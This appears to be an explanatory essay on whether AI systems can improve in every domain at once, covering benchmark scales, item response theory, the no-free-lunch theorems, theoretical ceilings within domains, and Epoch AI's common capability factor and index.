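# Can an AI system be made smarter in every domain at once, within practical limits on compute and time?

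## What would it mean for an AI system to get smarter in every domain?

A general-purpose AI system is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarizing a contract or operating a web browser. Developers regularly replace these systems with new versions, which people tend to call "smarter" than the old ones. This suggests that intelligence is a single quantity and that a system with more of it is better at everything. Whether a system can improve in every field at once, with the computers, money and time that developers have, depends partly on how such systems learn and partly on what "every" and "smarter" mean.

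A *domain* is a group of related tasks, such as mathematics, law or computer use, on which developers train a system or researchers test it. *Capability* means how well a system can do the tasks in a domain. Researchers can't observe capability directly, so they estimate it with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score indicates capability roughly as an exam mark indicates knowledge of a subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews evidence from before December 2025, reports that leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on graduate-level science questions. It also describes their capabilities as "jagged", because the same systems failed at some tasks that people find basic.

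### How developers build a general model

Today's general models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, which training adjusts. The network learns patterns from examples, without programmers writing rules for subjects such as contract law or algebra.

Developers first gather text, and often images and audio, from across the internet, discard duplicates and harmful material, and cut the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model then learns to predict this material, a stage called *pretraining*. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the method as self-supervised, because the correct answers come from the text itself. The model predicts a hidden or upcoming word, and the actual word shows how far off the prediction was. No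 one has to label the data, so the training set can be enormous. The goal of pretraining is a model that generalizes across tasks, rather than one built for a particular application, which is one reason to hope that more pretraining would help in many domains together.

The number that pretraining lowers is the *loss*, the model's average prediction error. For a text of N tokens the usual formula is

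L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually stood at position i. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before the division by N, and a token at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Since the loss is an average over a whole body of text, it can fall while predictions of one kind of text, say Welsh legal documents, get worse.

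After pretraining, developers adapt the model in *post-training*. They may continue training on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. They may also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. Sometimes human preferences determine the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Such checks are much easier to write for mathematics and programming than for legal advice, so post-training does not improve the model equally in every domain.

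Developers then connect the model to other components, such as a chat window, a browser or a memory, and release the result as a product. The released model uses *inference compute*, the computation used to answer each request. Reasoning systems use more of it because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, and less from larger models alone.

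Training compute is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and 20,000 such chips would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days if none had to wait for data. Actual pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A larger total requires faster chips, more chips or a longer run.

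### Three readings of the claim

The claim that a system can get smarter in every domain has at least three readings. *Across-the-board improvement* means that a change makes the system better in every measured domain. *Even improvement* also requires that the gaps between domains not widen. *Improvement without a ceiling* means that the system keeps improving in every domain indefinitely.

Take an invented case. A developer replaces version 1 of a model with version 2 and tests both on one benchmark per domain.

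| Domain | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Programming | 60% | 76% | +16 |
| Law | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| Computer use | 40% | 36% | −4 |
| Average | 55% | 66% | +11 |

The average rises by 11 points, and the developer could fairly advertise version 2 as the better model overall. But the improvement is neither across the board nor even, because the computer use score fell. If version 2 had instead scored 44% in computer use, every domain would have risen, so the improvement would be across the board. It would still not be even, because the gap between the best and worst domains would have grown from 30 points to 36. A rise of 10 points in each domain would satisfy both definitions, at least if a point represents the same amount of improvement in every domain.

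Chance makes the original table harder to interpret. If the computer-use benchmark has 100 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 40% will often score 5 points higher or lower by chance, so a fall of 4 points in a single run is weak evidence that the system got worse.

Comparing two versions of a system cannot show whether it is near the limit of a domain. The law score rose by only 2 points, perhaps because the system is already close to the best possible performance in law, or perhaps because version 2 had hardly any further legal training. Even a system that answers every question on a benchmark correctly may still have a great deal to learn about the domain. Some domains do seem to have a limit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* discusses chess, where the strongest programs make so few clear mistakes that their games tend to end in draws,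 and tournament organizers start games from unbalanced positions to find out which program is better.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers grants that the laws of physics as currently understood rule out endless growth in intelligence, but he thinks human minds are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit. If he is right, intelligence cannot literally improve without limit, and the practical question is how far away the limits are.

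### Why score points are not comparable units

To tell whether an AI system has improved in every domain, we only need to know whether the new version is better than the old one in each domain, for example whether version 2 is better at law than version 1. To tell whether it has improved equally, we also need to compare the sizes of the gains across domains, and percentage points don't allow that comparison.

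A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 40. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like these. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better. Benchmark scores likewise rank AI systems roughly but don't measure how far apart their capabilities are.

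A formula from item response theory, a statistical method that test designers also use for human exams, makes the difficulty concrete. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that expresses how sharply the benchmark separates systems of nearly equal capability. With α = 1, a system one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a system level with it scores 50%, and a system two units above it scores 88%. The 23 points from 27% to 50% thus correspond to one unit of capability, and the next 38 points to two.

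Suppose one domain's benchmark has a slope of α = 1 and another's has a slope of α = 4. Going from 50% to 60% on the first takes about 0.41 units of capability, while going from 80% to 90% on the second takes about 0.20. Both gains are ten points, but the first represents twice as much progress in capability. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, the step from 80% to 90% would be the larger one, at 0.81 units.

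Even these units depend on the choice of curve, because other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well and imply somewhat different distances. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses the formula above to merge many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This assumes that a single statistical dimension (a general capability factor) accounts for much of the variation in scores. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. The value for OpenAI's model GPT-5 changed from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch reset the scale. According to the same essay, the choice of curve hardly alters the broad picture. The essay describes a more serious problem, which is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. The difficulty and range of the tests therefore change along with the models, and an apparent acceleration may come from the models or the tests.

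Even if capability could be measured perfectly, how much a given improvement matters would depend on the task. For an autopilot, eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors may be all that matters. But a system that made a scientific breakthrough in one attempt out of a hundred would already be extremely valuable.

### Trained, tested and unmeasured domains

"Every domain" also needs a boundary. Developers deliberately train a system on some domains. Researchers test it on others that developers did not target, and a gain there may be a sign of *transfer*, an improvement in one domain from training in another. Many activities, such as settling a quarrel between colleagues, may have no good benchmark.

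Training and testing are hard to keep apart in practice. Pretraining text contains a little of almost everything, so few domains are wholly new to a large model. Models are also sometimes trained on the same questions that evaluators later use to test them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data contamination. A high score on a contaminated benchmark can look like transfer when it is partly recall.

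The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often perform impressively in tests but less well under real working conditions. Even in a measured domain, then, the score covers only part of the work. Evidence about unmeasured domains is indirect, so a claim about one needs some reason to think that performance there rises together with performance in the tested domains. The definition of across-the-board improvement mentions only *measured* domains because nobody could check a stronger version.

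### Where the assumption comes from

The assumption comes partly from people's habit of calling one another clever without naming a subject, which they carry over to machines. Its best-known theoretical source is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers). Because designing machines is one of these activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

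This argument relies on a single ability, machine design, but its conclusion covers intelligence as a whole. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that Good's claim is most natural if there is one unambiguous general intelligence that machines can have. Chalmers considers what follows without that assumption. Suppose G is an ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, so that systems with more G can build systems with still more G. Suppose H is some other ability that people care about. Repeated self-improvement raises G, but it raises H only as far as H correlates with G, or with the ability to build systems that have H. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy. On his version, Good's argument yields improvement in every domain only if every domain has such a link, and the argument cannot settle whether they all do,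 because that is an empirical question.

The human case gives some reason for doubt. Thorstad remarks that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was, yet much less capable of designing intelligent systems. Chalmers himself cautions that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, a quantity that doubles with every generation of machines rises by the same amount each time.

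Perhaps the oldest practical objection to forecasts like Good's is that hardware gains are slowing. Thorstad says this is because denser chips need more energy and can overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, however, Good estimates that computers would probably gain a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations running side by side. In 2010, Chalmers considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware.

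Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to improvements in hardware. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he expects many readers to balk at the idea that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks, including chess, Go and weather prediction, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly. For chess and Go, this evidence is weaker than it looks because the survey measured performance in Elo points. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds.

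## Does any theorem rule out a system that is good at everything?

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, two results from the 1990s, show that no algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems. They seem at first to rule out a system that is good at everything.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem for learning. A learning algorithm, or learner, receives training examples, which are inputs with their correct labels, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. It then predicts the labels of other inputs. Wolpert counted only the errors on inputs outside the training examples and averaged them over every possible rule for assigning labels, weighting each rule equally. If each prediction counts as either right or wrong, every learner has the same average error, including one that guesses at random.

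Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a companion theorem for algorithms that search for the candidate with the lowest cost, perhaps the shortest route for a delivery van. They assumed a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible costs. A problem is then a function f that gives each candidate a cost, and there are |Y|^|X| such functions, where |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| the number of possible costs. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number m of candidates tried,

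Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where d is the list of costs found so far and P is the probability of getting that list. Any measure of how well the search went depends on d, so the two algorithms have the same average performance over all functions. Even if the goal is a low cost, an algorithm that always moves towards lower costs does no better on this average than one that always moves towards higher costs. The theorem counts only new candidates, so returning to an old one carries no penalty, and it leaves running time out of account.

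### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose only three inputs exist, A, B and C, and each is labelled 0 or 1. There are 2³ = 8 possible labelling rules. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One learner predicts that C has the same label as B, and another predicts the opposite.

| A | B | C | "Repeat B" | "Reverse B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
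| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both learners are right four times out of eight, and no other learner can do better or worse. Whatever labels A and B have, exactly two of the eight rules fit them, and those two rules differ only in the label of C. For instance, a learner that has seen the labels 0 and 1 cannot tell the rule 0-1-0 from the rule 0-1-1. Either prediction is right under one rule and wrong under the other. If the learner predicts 0 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q, its expected number of correct predictions over the two rules is q + (1 − q) = 1, again half.

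The proof works because all eight rules have equal weight. Suppose instead that the rules 0-0-0 and 1-1-1 each have a 30% probability, and the other six share the remaining 40% equally. "Repeat B" is then right about 73% of the time, and "Reverse B" only about 27%. A modest tendency for inputs to have the same label is enough to make one learner much better than the other.

The equality also depends on how errors are scored. In a working paper on the same theorem, Wolpert notes that it can fail when the scoring penalizes larger errors more than smaller ones. If the penalty is the square of the error, a learner that always predicts 0.5 for C has an average penalty of 0.25, while one that always predicts 0, or always predicts 1, has an average penalty of 0.5. The lower penalty comes only from choosing the midpoint, which takes no more information about C than choosing 0 or 1.

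*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes another version of the theorem that involves no average. For every learner, there is a task on which it will probably do badly but another learner does perfectly. So no system can be good at everything if "everything" includes every mathematically possible task. But the theorem doesn't imply that the task a system fails at is one anyone would want done.

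### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published an essay against the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted. Part of his case was that general intelligence does not exist, for which he cited the no-free-lunch theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) With its unstated step filled in, Chollet's argument runs as follows:

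1. Intelligence is an algorithm for solving problems.
2. No algorithm beats chance on average over all possible problems.
3. A general intelligence would have to beat chance on that average.
4. So there is no general intelligence, and every intelligent system is specialized for particular problems.

The third step is the weak one. People who ask whether a system could be good at everything mean fields like law, chemistry and cookery, and none of these is a random draw from the set of all possible problems. A system could do well in every such field and still do no better than chance on average across that whole set, as the theorem requires.

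Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, it sets the probability that the next flip is heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a program with the number 0.73 built in does best from the start. But Laplace's rule gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and it would also get close to the right probability for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, where the specialized program would fail badly.

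A person is more general still. Given the sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule slowly settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person sees the pattern and soon predicts each flip with near certainty. Yudkowsky places *Solomonoff induction* beyond people. This idealized method considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight, though no computer can carry it out exactly. Each predictor in the sequence from the fixed number to Solomonoff induction is more general than the one before it, in the sense that it does well in a wider range of worlds that contain patterns.

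In a world without patterns, the more general predictor's breadth increases its loss only slightly. For a fair coin, the lowest possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.693 per flip. Over 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule has a loss per flip that is higher by at most ln(1,001)/1,000, or about 0.007.

Chollet also argued from observation that intelligence is specialized. He pointed out that the AI systems of 2017 played Go or sorted images, that an octopus is specialized for being an octopus, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky answered that people drive cars, fly aeroplanes and have walked on the Moon, although evolution prepared them for none of these. What people had learned on Earth still applied on the Moon because the physics is the same. The observation about AI is also out of date, since one language model now writes software and answers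 exam questions in law and chemistry.

Chollet has since made a different argument that does not depend on the theorem. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that there is a limit to how efficiently any system can turn experience into general knowledge. Such a limit would cap the speed of learning but would not confine a learner to a few domains. Towell objects that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees weaknesses in human intelligence wherever evolution did not test it. This overstates the theorem, which guarantees only that weaknesses exist somewhere among all possible problems, most of which are patternless.

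### Do real problems look like random ones?

Whether the theorems matter in practice depends on how closely the problems people care about resemble an even draw from all possible problems. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, if every problem in a finite collection is equally likely, all optimization algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the collection is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which candidate solution has which score, in any problem in the collection, gives a problem that is also in the collection. Suppose a collection contains only problems in which similar bridge designs have similar scores. Shuffling the scores destroys that similarity, so the collection is not closed under permutation, and some search algorithms can do better on it than others. Igel and Toussaint report that the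 problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to be closed in this way, and that closed collections are a negligible share of all collections.

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) goes further and concludes that no such theorems exist for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. This has limited practical importance because digital computers store numbers with finite precision, so every problem they handle is still in the finite setting of Wolpert and Macready.

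For learning, Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A typical string of a million random digits can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. The probability that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance that a program can be 21 or more bits shorter is less than one in a million.

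This gives a test of whether real data could have come from an even draw. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, which take 10,000 bits to write down. If the labels were random, the probability that some program of at most 3,000 bits could reproduce them from the inputs would be at most 2^(−6,999). Goldblum and colleagues ran a test of this kind on tables of data and on two standard collections of labelled images. They trained neural networks to predict the labels, then added up the bits needed to store the network, the code and the corrections to its mistakes. For most of the tables and for both image collections, the total was far below the number of bits needed to list the labels, so they could reject random labels with extremely high confidence.

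A second experiment bears more directly on breadth. The researchers took tables from unrelated subjects, including clicks on advertisements and airline delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. They then trained a network on these pictures that was designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. In these pictures they are not, because the order of the columns is arbitrary. The network still predicted new cases well, and its bias towards simple rules accounted for nearly all of that success. Language models have a similar bias. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave far higher probabilities to number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to sequences from longer ones, and the bias was stronger in its larger versions. Untrained networks with random weights were also biased towards simple sequences.

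This is good evidence against the even draw, but weaker evidence that one system can master every domain. People had collected these datasets because they expected to find patterns in them, and predicting airline delays better than chance is far from expertise. The experiments do show that very different domains share enough structure for one kind of learner to make progress in all of them.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats an even distribution of problems as a mathematical tool for showing that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets. He never claimed that real problems are evenly distributed. He adds that knowing they are unevenly distributed does not show which algorithm suits them. In his view, replies based on program length simply assume one particular distribution.

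He is right that no purely logical argument justifies the preference for simple explanations, but human learning lacks that justification too. In his own example, a scientist tests several methods on held-out data and keeps the *worst* one. On average over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who keeps the best. Nobody concludes from this that science is impossible, and it is no stronger an argument against a machine that relies on the same regularities as scientists.

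### Weighting problems by simplicity

If an even average over problems is the wrong yardstick, another weighting might be better. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds with new observations and rewards. Their formula is

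Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−10), about one in a thousand. One that takes 30 bits counts about a million times less.

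Under this definition, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would rank above it, since it can exploit regularities in a great many environments.

An ideal agent called AIXI achieves the maximum score on the universal intelligence measure. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because its measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the intelligence measure can also only be approached in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical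 test.

Even the ideal agent does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table. For each note in turn, he asks a player "Yes or No?" and hands it over if the answer is yes. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but on the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who says it. A player too dull to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Better learning brings higher rewards in most simple environments, but it lowers them in environments designed so that learning leads to worse outcomes.

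The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

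A more important difficulty is that Υ is a weighted sum, so like an average of benchmark scores, it can rise while performance in some environments falls. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts a very similar definition of general intelligence but denies that it can be reduced to a single linear quantity without arbitrary choices. On that view, a system can be extremely general and still fail at some tasks that look obvious. A definition of general intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in every domain, although it shows that broad competence is a coherent goal.

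### Ceilings within a domain

Other limits apply to particular problems, however good a system is at others. The simplest is *irreducible noise*. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and nothing else about the flip is known, the best strategy is to predict heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. Predicting heads on a random 70% of flips and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Even a predictor that knows the exact bias can't get its average log loss below −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. The formulas that researchers fit to language-model training include a similar minimum loss for text.

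Whether noise is irreducible depends on the information available. A camera that recorded the coin's speed and spin as it left the hand might allow much better predictions. A system stuck at 70% may be limited by its data rather than by the domain, and its score alone isn't enough to tell which.

*Chaotic systems* follow fixed rules, but small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. A standard example is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. The error roughly doubles at each step on average. If we know the starting value to within one part in a million, a forecast is useless after about 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. Weather behaves similarly. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at around two weeks,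 though the average July temperature is predictable much further ahead.

In *solved games*, no system can do better than perfect play. Anyone can learn to draw every game of noughts and crosses, and even the most intelligent opponent can't beat someone who has. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is also a draw if both sides play perfectly. A stronger checkers program could still set better traps for fallible opponents or use less computation, but it could not beat a perfect player.

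*Computationally hard problems* have correct answers that take too long to find. A salesman looking for the shortest tour that visits 30 cities and returns home has 29!/2, or about 4.4 × 10³⁰, tours to choose from. A computer that checked 10¹⁵ tours a second would need about 140 million years. A cleverer method that builds up the shortest tour from smaller pieces needs only about 10¹² steps for 30 cities, but about 10³⁴ for 100. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly, though nobody has proved it. Perfect play in chess on boards of arbitrary size has been proved to take exponentially growing time in the worst case.

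This limit is less severe than it sounds because it concerns guaranteed solutions to the hardest cases. Programs have found provably shortest tours for some maps with tens of thousands of points, and a tour 1% longer than the shortest is usually good enough for a delivery company.

A system's design can also limit its performance more than the problem itself does. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it cannot run some simple algorithms. Letting the model write out intermediate steps helps, but it can work with only a finite length of text at a time.

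No amount of time is enough to solve an *undecidable problem*. The best known is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that it stops and stopping if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. A system can still settle many individual cases, and a better system can settle more, but no system can settle them all.

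### How predictable are people?

For most domains, nobody knows what the best possible performance is, and the disagreement is sharpest over social prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting political events such as elections has a high irreducible error and that trained people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at this task.

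The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, supports their general point. Its organizers gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades at age 15. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. This shows how little the methods of the time could predict from the survey data. But a few thousand families are a small training set, and richer information might lower the error.

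Later evidence on AI forecasting casts some doubt on the prediction about political events. The investment firm Bridgewater reported in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that a system built on language models matched superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts, on a forecasting benchmark. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, the system did worse than the market price, but an average of the two did better than the price alone.

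Matching the best people does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not *meaningfully* outperform people, because if the best people were already at the ceiling, a system at the ceiling would only match them. The result for the combined forecast is harder to reconcile with the claim, because if adding the system's forecasts to the market price reduces the error, the price had not reached the ceiling. How much room remains is unclear, and a small gain over the price would still be compatible with their claim.

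### What the theorems leave open

No theorem prevents a new system from being better than an old one in every structured domain where the old one could still improve. Suppose that for each of these domains there is a program that beats the old system. A combined system could identify the domain of each task and pass the task to the right program. If it identified domains reliably, it would be better in all of them, though it would have to store and run all the programs.

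Choosing the right program doesn't have to take much data either. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the best one, there is a more than 99% probability that its error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. They call this impractical because someone would first have to build and test all those models. Whether the same training can improve a single network in many domains is an empirical question.

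The ceilings do rule out strict improvement in every measured domain once a system reaches the ceiling in one of them. A system that already predicts the 70% coin as well as possible cannot improve at it, even if its mathematics could get far better. The most a developer can then do is improve the other domains without making that one worse.

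## Do scores in different domains rise together?

Scores in different domains mostly rise together. AI models that do well in mathematics tend to do well in programming, science and law too, and a single number per model predicts much of its performance across dozens of benchmarks. This could mean that one underlying ability drives every score, or that developers work on every domain at once. The difference matters most in domains that no developer has worked on, because only a shared ability would raise scores there.

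### How researchers extract a common factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. These five models are invented:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| D | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| E | 60% | 70% | 70% |

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the scores on two benchmarks are related. Here it is 0.9 between mathematics and programming, 0.8 between mathematics and law, and 0.6 between programming and law.

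*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models. It first puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each column then has a variance of 1, so the three columns have a total variance of 3. The weights are 0.62 for mathematics, 0.57 for programming and 0.54 for law. The weighted sum, called the first component, has a variance of 2.54, which is 85% of the total. Model E scores 2.06 on it, D scores 1.61 and A scores −2.06. When all the weights are positive, as they are here, researchers often interpret the first component as a *general capability factor*.

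The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Its weights are −0.11, −0.62 and 0.78, so it mainly separates models that are relatively good at law from models that are relatively good at programming. It accounts for 14% of the variance.

Moderate correlations are enough to produce a large first component. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. For 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 53%. Even random data has a largest component, so researchers often run a *parallel analysis*, which repeats the calculation on random tables of the same size and keeps only the components larger than chance would produce.

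Scores in some domains can fall even when one factor explains most of the variance. In the table, one factor accounts for 85% of the variance, but replacing model B with model C would raise mathematics by 10 points and law by 20 while lowering programming by 10. The factor also doesn't measure whether models perform equally well in every domain, because the method subtracts each column's average. If every model scored 40 points lower in law, all the correlations would stay the same.

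### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, with at least five models scored on both benchmarks in every pair. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, so percentage points don't have to be comparable across benchmarks. The median correlation between pairs was 0.73. If capabilities roughly follow a bell curve, this means that a typical pair of benchmarks puts two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

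The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's more detailed account lists 15 benchmarks and reverses the two medians, so the gap is weak evidence that scores in related subjects correlate more strongly. In both versions, the correlation between unrelated subjects is high.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

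The second component was much weaker, and the parallel analysis found it only borderline significant. It had positive weights for benchmarks of *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as operating a computer or building a factory in a video game, and negative weights for two visual benchmarks and the hardest FrontierMath tier. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, so the component probably reflects its priorities. A developer's choices can therefore shift one group of scores relative to another, though in this dataset the shift was small compared with the overall difference between strong and weak models.

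### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, so Epoch uses the item response formula to link the benchmarks through models tested on more than one.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. The model is then two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is three units harder. If a later model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, it is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and therefore four above the old one's. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on the old benchmark. The real index estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best match the known scores.

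If success in one domain had little to do with success in another, the index's assumption of a single dimension would be wrong, and a model's index value would predict its individual scores badly. Epoch instead reports a very good match, with a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks. However, the lowest correlation is only 0.46, and some correlation is inevitable because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

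Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. The frontier, meaning the highest value reached by any model so far, has risen as follows in Epoch AI's table of models released up to August 2026:

| Frontier model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
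| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year. The intervals for the last two models overlap almost completely, so the table can't show which is more capable.

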